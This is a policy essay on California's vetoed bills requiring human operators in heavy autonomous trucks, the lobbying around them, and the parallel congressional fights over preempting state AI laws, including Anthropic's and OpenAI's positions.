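In early 2023 California allowed driverless cars but no automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, even for testing. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had excluded them because heavier vehicles do more damage in a crash. After years of industry lobbying, the DMV scheduled a workshop for 27 January on whether to change this. Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry introduced AB 316 the day before the workshop.

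The bill would have required a "human safety operator" inside any automated vehicle of that weight on public roads, trained to operate the vehicle and shut it off. Manufacturers would also have had to report collisions to the DMV within ten days, according to La's *Regulate driverless trucks*. The Assembly passed the bill by 69 votes to 4 in May and the Senate by 36 to 2 in September, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*.

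The unions behind the bill argued that San Francisco's problems with robotaxis would be far worse with trucks. A firefighter can move a stalled car but not an 80,000-pound truck, and a truck that braked suddenly on a freeway could cause a pile-up. Someone in the cab could take over after a malfunction or a hack. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis, *AB 316* (2023), added that drivers carry fire extinguishers, and that 83% of the people killed in crashes involving large trucks were outside the truck.

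Jobs were the other reason. The committee cited an estimate that full adoption of automated trucks could put about 461,000 long-distance drivers' jobs at risk. The estimate came from a study released by the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which opposed the bill and expected layoffs to be slow and many drivers to move to shorter routes. Labour makes up roughly 40% of the cost of trucking, so a company that must keep paying someone to sit in the cab has much less reason to automate. This is why both sides fought so hard over the human operator requirement.

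AVIA and its allies, including the California Chamber of Commerce, told the committee that legislators should leave safety standards to experts at the DMV and the highway patrol. The committee's staff were sceptical. The DMV had never suspended a permit because of how a vehicle drove, even after cars blocked streets for hours and one drove into a construction zone. It had sometimes let a company expand within weeks of such incidents.

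Neither side could prove much about safety. In 2024 Farrah told the Senate that autonomous trucks had gone more than seven years and millions of miles without a death. But Americans drive about 100 million miles per road death, so a few million miles without one would be unremarkable. Most of those truck miles were also driven with a person aboard, so they weren't evidence of how safe the trucks would be without one. But a person aboard is not a reliable safeguard, because people are bad at watching a machine that almost never needs them. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its safety driver had been looking at a phone.

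### The veto and the lobbying

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 316 on 22 September 2023. In his *AB 316 Veto Message* (2023), he called the bill unnecessary because the DMV already had the authority to write rules and suspend permits. He also ordered a state review of the effect on jobs. AVIA "led opposition to the bill", according to FreightWaves' *Governor vetoes autonomous trucking ban in California*, and Farrah welcomed the veto. Both houses had passed the bill by more than the two-thirds needed for an override, but the legislature, which has not overridden a veto since 1979, let the deadline pass.

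The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* reported that Aguiar-Curry called the industry's description of the bill as a "ban" on autonomous trucks a "disheartening mischaracterization". She had a point, since companies could have kept developing automated trucks with a person aboard, and the requirement could have ended after five years. The existing DMV rule, which AVIA was content to leave with the regulator, was stricter because it excluded heavy automated vehicles altogether. But the bill would have banned *driverless* trucks, to use Newsom's word, and those are what AVIA's members want to sell.

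The Lever's investigation of the lobbying, *Lobbyists Push Self-Driving Trucks Law Through California, No Safety Operators Required*, traced these sums for 2023 up to the veto. 404 Media republished it.

| Organisation | Reported spending | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| AVIA | $90,000 | AB 316, AV regulation and data-reporting rules |
| Waymo | $80,000 | AB 316, truck regulation and other measures |
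| Aurora | $75,000 | AB 316 and truck regulation |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | $56,000 | AB 316 and nearly two dozen other bills |
| Daimler Trucks | $32,000 | AB 316 |

The total is $333,000, but an unknown part of it was spent on other business. The Leadership Group also bought a $263.64 dinner for two officials in the governor's business office, including its director, Dee Dee Myers. Three months later, the office publicly opposed the bill. It told The Lever that it had met with both sides and wanted to encourage innovation and jobs.

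None of this shows that lobbying money caused the veto. The same lobbying failed badly with legislators, and the sums were small for a dispute over an entire industry. The Lever gave no figures for the unions, which also lobbied hard and brought a convoy of trucks to the capitol. Access to the governor's office seems to have mattered more than spending. Newsom, a former mayor of San Francisco with long ties to technology companies, may also have needed little persuading.

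The Cruise crash tested Newsom's confidence in the DMV ten days after the veto. The department suspended Cruise's permits that month, showing that it would use its powers, as AVIA had said. But it acted only after a serious injury and a dispute over withheld video, when people had been complaining about Cruise's cars for more than a year.

### The 2024 bills and California's truck rules

Aguiar-Curry tried again with AB 2286, a nearly identical bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 27 September 2024. This time he argued partly that California had fallen behind. Newsom (2024), in *AB 2286 Veto Message*, noted that 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing of heavy AVs and that California was the only state actively prohibiting them. The bill's backers had not accepted the amendments his office offered. Two days later he also vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models.

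Newsom vetoed AB 3061 on the same day as AB 2286. AB 3061 would have required companies to report collisions, miles travelled and every time a vehicle became immobilised. He supported its aim but considered the timetable "infeasible" for the DMV, according to *California governor signs veto autonomous vehicle law*. This veto is harder to reconcile with trust in regulators than the veto of AB 2286, because AB 3061 would have given the regulator more information. The committee analysis of AB 316 had found that San Francisco learned of many stalled robotaxis only from emergency calls, and that companies did not have to report them to the DMV.

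Newsom did sign AB 1777. From July 2026 it lets police send a manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, since there is no driver to ticket. It also requires manufacturers to give emergency crews a way to talk to the company and direct its vehicles away from a scene. California therefore had binding rules on how driverless cars deal with first responders a week before NHTSA appealed to the industry.

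The truck rules took much longer than Newsom had suggested. In 2023 he expected a draft within months, but a year later the draft was still open for comment. It limited heavy AVs to roads with speed limits of 50 miles an hour or more, barred them from carrying passengers or hazardous materials, and required companies to get permits in stages. The DMV formally proposed rules in April 2025 and revised them that December. Under the proposal, companies would have to test trucks with a safety driver, then without one, before deploying them commercially. Leaving the matter to the DMV kept driverless trucks off California's roads for years but, unlike AB 316, let the department admit them when it was ready.

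### Warning triangles

A federal rule written without automation in mind creates a similar problem for driverless trucks. When a commercial truck stops on or beside a highway, its driver must put out warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes, some of them at least 100 feet from the truck. A truck with nobody aboard cannot do this, and a company could rarely get someone there in time.

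In 2023 Waymo and Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration to let them use flashing beacons mounted on the cab instead. The agency refused in December 2024 because the companies had not shown that beacons would be at least as safe. Aurora sued, and in October 2025 the agency, by then under the Trump administration, gave Aurora a temporary waiver. AVIA wants a permanent change for the whole industry, so it praised the warning-device provision in the BUILD America 250 Act.

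Beacons on the cab start at once, and nobody has to walk along a dark highway to place them. But a triangle well behind the truck can warn drivers approaching over a hill or around a bend before they can see the cab. Tests could settle much of this, so an engineering agency is better suited to decide it than to decide whether society should keep truck drivers.

### Trusting regulators in Sacramento and limiting them in Washington

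AVIA appealed to the California Assembly in March 2023, the same month it published its *Federal Policy Framework for Our AV Future* (2023). In the appeal, it praised a state agency's power to decide when automated vehicles were safe enough to deploy, but it has since supported H.R. 7390, a federal bill that would limit that power.

AVIA could reconcile the two by saying that expert agencies should set safety standards, with NHTSA responsible for the vehicle and state agencies for its operation. The coalition's letter on AB 316 fits this position fairly well, since it described the DMV as working "in consultation with NHTSA". It was also reasonable to prefer the DMV's process to a hard-to-amend statute when there was no federal standard.

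But the California framework went well beyond regulating operation. The DMV could refuse a permit if it was not satisfied that the technology was safe. That is a judgement about performance, which AVIA's proposals would reserve for the federal government. H.R. 7390 would probably override such a refusal just as it would override a ban passed by legislators. AVIA also does not object when legislators make the decision in its favour, and Farrah has praised state laws that permit deployment.

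The positions therefore fit a single strategy, but not a single principle about who should decide. In each case AVIA has backed the institution more likely to let its members operate without a person aboard. Trade associations normally act this way, and it doesn't make AVIA wrong about AB 316. But it does mean legislators should give little weight to AVIA's praise for a regulator's expertise and look instead at what the regulator has done.

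## What the record is said to show about AI companies and state AI laws

Congress has debated overriding state AI laws since 2025, using many of the arguments it had already heard about driverless vehicles. Some writers cite the AV record to show the harm caused by delay, while others cite it to show why companies need outside supervision.

### The attempts to override state AI laws

The AI moratorium would have barred most state and local regulation of AI for ten years. House Republicans put it in their 2025 tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. Late that year, Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill and failed again. President Trump then turned to executive action. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes that action and the bill that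 followed.

| Attempt | Intended effect on state AI laws | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI moratorium, 2025 | Bar most of them for ten years | Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | Override them by federal statute | Congress left it out |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Challenge them in court and withhold some broadband grants | No court ruling on its legal theory |
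| White House framework, March 2026 | Replace them with a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not enacted it |
| Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | Treat some as already preempted by federal rules | Still a proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Stop new state duties on AI developers in three areas | Sponsors are rewriting it |

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but federal pressure may still have an effect. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which put extensive duties on the makers of systems used in decisions such as hiring and housing. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because the governor had already expressed doubts about the original law, as noted in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*,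 a Carnegie Endowment analysis (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025).

Other states continued to legislate. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. These laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, introduced by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had pressed for data on stalled robotaxis. It would set national rules on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and stop states from adding their own duties for developers in those areas. In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. H.R. 7390, the AV bill, would do nearly the reverse, since it mainly targets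 state bans, the strictest kind of rule.

Congress has not passed any of this. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to remain after that, although they think the change in control could lead to a federal standard.

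### Where the two fights met

The moratorium would have affected driverless vehicles directly, because their driving systems are AI. Days before the Senate vote, Obernolte told a House subcommittee that the moratorium would allow more self-driving vehicles onto roads across the country, according to Bloomberg Government's *Self-Driving Cars Seen Benefiting From AI Rule Pause in Tax Bill* (2025). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposed the moratorium partly to protect state AV laws.

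If Obernolte was right, the moratorium would have been better for AV companies than any of the bills written for them, because it would have freed them from many state rules without requiring them to prepare a safety case. The FRONTIER Act would do much less for them because it covers only developers of the most advanced models.

### Frazier and Thierer's case for preemption

Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argue that more people died because the 2017 AV bills failed. In the institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026), they reason that AVs are safer than human drivers and that a federal law would have spread them sooner. They think state AI laws could now cause a similar loss.

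Insurance researchers found a 68% lower crash rate for Waymo, which is good evidence that one company's AVs are safer. The evidence on deaths is weaker because human drivers would cause only three or four deaths over the 360 million miles that AVIA's members have logged, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

Frazier and Thierer also write that there was already "clear evidence" of greater safety when Congress failed to enact the 2017 bills. That claim is much too strong, because legislators did not yet have a safety record to rely on. No company ran a commercial service without safety drivers at the time. Even Waymo One, the paid service that Waymo launched around Phoenix in December 2018, kept them aboard.

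A federal law probably wouldn't have spread AVs much sooner, either. The technology wasn't ready, and a statute could not have changed that directly. The higher cap on exemptions would have helped companies that wanted to remove the steering wheel, but Waymo built its business with cars that have one. Frazier and Thierer count just ten cities that have authorised AVs, while Farrah counted 26 states whose laws permit deployment. This suggests that something other than state law is holding the companies back in much of the country.

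Their argument also has an internal tension. They dismiss the bills' opponents by saying that preemption would have been "relatively minimal" and that states could have gone on regulating road safety mostly as before. They even complain that the bills left restrictive state and local rules alone. But the less the bills would have changed, the less harm their failure can have done. They would have to show that the federal parts, such as the exemptions or the certainty they would have given investors, would have made a large difference by themselves.

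Frazier and Thierer open with the 278,000 people who died on American roads between 2018 and 2024. They concede that the bills would not have prevented all of these deaths, but the number still gives a misleading sense of scale. If an earlier law had given AVIA's members ten times their actual mileage, their vehicles would have driven an extra 3.2 billion miles. Human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so they would have caused about 32 deaths over that distance. If AVs reduced deaths by as much as Waymo reduces crashes, the law would have saved about 22 people.

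Frazier and Thierer could fairly reply that growth compounds, because a fleet that starts earlier collects more data and may be far larger by the 2030s, when most of the benefit would come. The point matters, but it is a forecast rather than a count of lives already lost.

The comparison with AI depends on what state AI laws do. Frazier and Thierer cite more than 1,500 pending proposals, though they acknowledge that some are not regulatory, and many bills never pass. Fu and Phillips-Robins reported that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, most of them narrow. Twenty-two states, for example, banned using AI to make child sexual abuse material or other non-consensual sexual images. Laws like these seem unlikely to delay a useful product the way a ban on driverless trucks does.

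Their worry is more plausible for rules on how companies build models. A strict robotaxi law in Boston does not affect robotaxis in Phoenix, but a developer that has to change how it trains a model to comply with one state's law will probably make that change for everyone. Frazier and Thierer therefore want states to stop regulating how leading models are trained, evaluated and launched, and to focus on measures such as AI literacy.

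### The case for outside supervision

Missy Cummings, an expert on automated systems who became NHTSA's senior safety adviser in late 2021, drew a different lesson in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023). She argued that AI fails in ways its makers do not predict. Self-driving cars braked hard for no apparent reason, and a Cruise robotaxi hit an articulated bus because its software wrongly predicted the position of the back of the bus. She wrote that companies tended to blame people for such failures, and that too few regulators understood the technology well enough to challenge them. She opposed banning or even pausing AI, but concluded that AI companies should not police themselves and that agencies should limit where and how AI operates, using permits where necessary.

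Some of Cummings's claims now look weak. She linked automotive AI to at least 25 deaths, but that figure combines AVs with driver assistance, which AVIA insists on treating separately. Her claim that self-driving cars had about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions predates the newer Waymo results. She also described language models as guessing machines that could not cope with missing information, but in June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies.

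Her argument about institutions has held up better, and it doesn't depend on AI being incompetent. Cruise's false report to NHTSA and the companies' refusal to tell Markey how often remote workers step in both came after her article and support this argument. Philip Koopman's warning about appeals for trust also supports it, though his warning concerns AVs, not AI models.

Frazier and Thierer's evidence is compatible with Cummings's, because a technology can be safer than what it replaces even if the companies that sell it withhold information. Waymo built part of its safety record in California, under state permits and federal crash reporting. This shows that a company could develop a good product under those rules, though it doesn't prove that the rules made Waymo's cars safer.

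### What Congress has usually given in return

Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at how Congress had treated earlier technologies, from air travel to genetically modified food, and found that it does not typically override state law without putting a federal rule in its place. They also cite a Supreme Court ruling that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates private conduct there. The moratorium was unpopular, and it was also unusual because it included no federal rule to replace the state laws.

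Car emissions regulation is said to be the closest precedent for both the autonomous vehicle and AI industries. California set the first American limits in the 1960s, and carmakers argued that the state was a special case. When New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering limits, the carmakers asked for national standards. In 1967 Congress overrode the other states but let California seek waivers. The industry had found that it could tolerate two sets of rules but not many.

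Fu and Phillips-Robins say preemption is most likely to succeed after conflicting state laws start to multiply but before they become entrenched. In September 2025, they found little conflict among state AI laws. States have since passed more, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, so the laws do not yet diverge very much.

Fu and Phillips-Robins also reverse the usual analogy between self-driving cars and AI. They think states are well placed to regulate the deployment of self-driving cars, because roads and local preferences differ. They think the case for federal rules is strongest for developing AI models, which is a national business with large economies of scale and risks to national security. On this view, Congress could reasonably leave robotaxis to the states and still take over the regulation of frontier AI. But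 they warn supporters of preemption that a single federal regulator can also become a bottleneck.

### How the lobbying compares

The AI industry has taken up the word "patchwork" from the autonomous vehicle industry. In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, asking for federal policy instead of a patchwork of state laws. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want national standards to avoid a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

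OpenAI's later position concedes more to the states. In June 2026 it proposed writing recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach it called "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). By contrast, AVIA's federal plan does not copy California's permit system.

Both industries cite competition with China as a reason for uniform rules. Frazier and Thierer attribute China's progress in AVs partly to its treatment of them as a "strategic industry". But they also say China allows local experiments that complement national policy, which supports coordinating with local governments more than removing their powers.

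Supporters of preemption in both fields have also tried to attach it to bills that Congress felt it had to pass. But senators could vote on the AI moratorium separately, so they could remove it without endangering the tax bill. Attaching a provision to a highway bill will not protect it either if its opponents can force a separate vote.

Frontier AI companies also write and publish their own frameworks for managing severe risks, much as an AV company might write a safety case. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July, requires yearly independent audits of whether leading AI companies follow their frameworks. That is tougher than the on-request safety case in H.R. 7390, but an auditor would still be measuring a company against promises it wrote itself.

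Both industries have resisted stronger mandates, and in California they won vetoes two days apart. Newsom first vetoed AB 2286, the second bill to require human operators in autonomous trucks, and then SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against extreme harm. OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes and then told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

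The timing is weak evidence of a common cause, since both vetoes came near Newsom's deadline for acting on hundreds of bills. His reasons also differed. He said the DMV already had authority over trucks, while he faulted SB 1047 for singling out large models whether or not people used them in risky settings. California had no equivalent of the DMV for frontier AI, so its legislature had to write a new law, SB 53, which relies on transparency.

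### Anthropic's record

Anthropic is the hardest AI company to fit into a comparison with AVIA. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", according to the news report *In 10 years, all bets are off*. He sympathised with worries about inconsistent state laws and China, but wanted a federal transparency standard. A year later, Anthropic said in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own proposed framework.

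Anthropic's draft legislation looked quite different. In October 2026 *Politico* published a bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the bill would have preempted the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would have required outside evaluations but let evaluators certify themselves. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court. The court would have given no deference to the department's judgement and would have had to consider the harm to the developer.

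The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. H.R. 7390 would similarly take away a state's power to refuse AVs. Hashim judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall, though better on company security and on the risks of AI that automates AI research.

Anthropic said it would revise the preemption language. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei said on 7 December that staff had drafted the text after requests from congressional offices and had gone beyond their task, and that he had not read it. His account may well be true, but a company's draft bill is better evidence of what its lobbyists were asking for than its essays are.

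### Where the industries differ

AVs have a federal regulator, NHTSA, which can order recalls even without a performance standard for automated driving. The nearest federal body for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates models for national security risks and writes guidelines. NHTSA could still act if a bill removed state powers over AVs, but an AI bill might have to create an agency that could do the same. Preemption is therefore riskier for AI, which lacks a strong federal regulator.

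Crashes are also easier to count than most harms from AI, and analysts can compare crashes per mile with the rate for human drivers. Frazier and Thierer say that "real-world results, not speculative fears" should guide policy, and for cars that is often good advice. It works less well for the risks in the Illinois law, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control, because regulators cannot wait for enough disasters to measure those risks. But the lack of data is not simply a reason for more regulation, since it also makes it easier to justify a costly rule that prevents nothing.

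AVs mostly cause local harm. When a robotaxi blocks a fire engine, the city knows and bears the consequences. An AI model developed in California could contribute to a cyberattack anywhere, and other states can do little about how its developer trained it. This is a good reason for federal rules, but not for removing state rules before federal ones exist.

AI companies also disagree more openly than AVIA's members, who may disagree in private but have a common position through the association. xAI sued to stop Colorado's law, while Anthropic has supported several state transparency laws, so no single company's statements can represent the AI industry's position.

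### Asking for binding rules

Dario Amodei (November 2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for binding federal rules on all frontier AI companies, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Anthropic had voluntarily adopted some of these measures and that the proposals had been poorly received elsewhere.

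Asking for federal rules does not by itself set Anthropic apart from AVIA, which also asks for them. A company can want regulation because it brings certainty, binds rivals or displaces something stricter. A better test is whether the government could use the rule to stop the company from doing something it wants to do. AVIA's safety case would mostly fail that test, because companies could deploy without NHTSA's approval. Its support for the BUILD America 250 Act is better evidence that it would accept limits, since that bill would require an autonomous truck to be at least as safe as one with a human driver.

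Amodei's proposal passes the test more clearly. The power to block a training run could hurt Anthropic a great deal, even if the rule also held back its competitors. If Anthropic backs that power in legislative text without demanding that states lose theirs first, it will have departed from AVIA's approach, which the October draft did not do.
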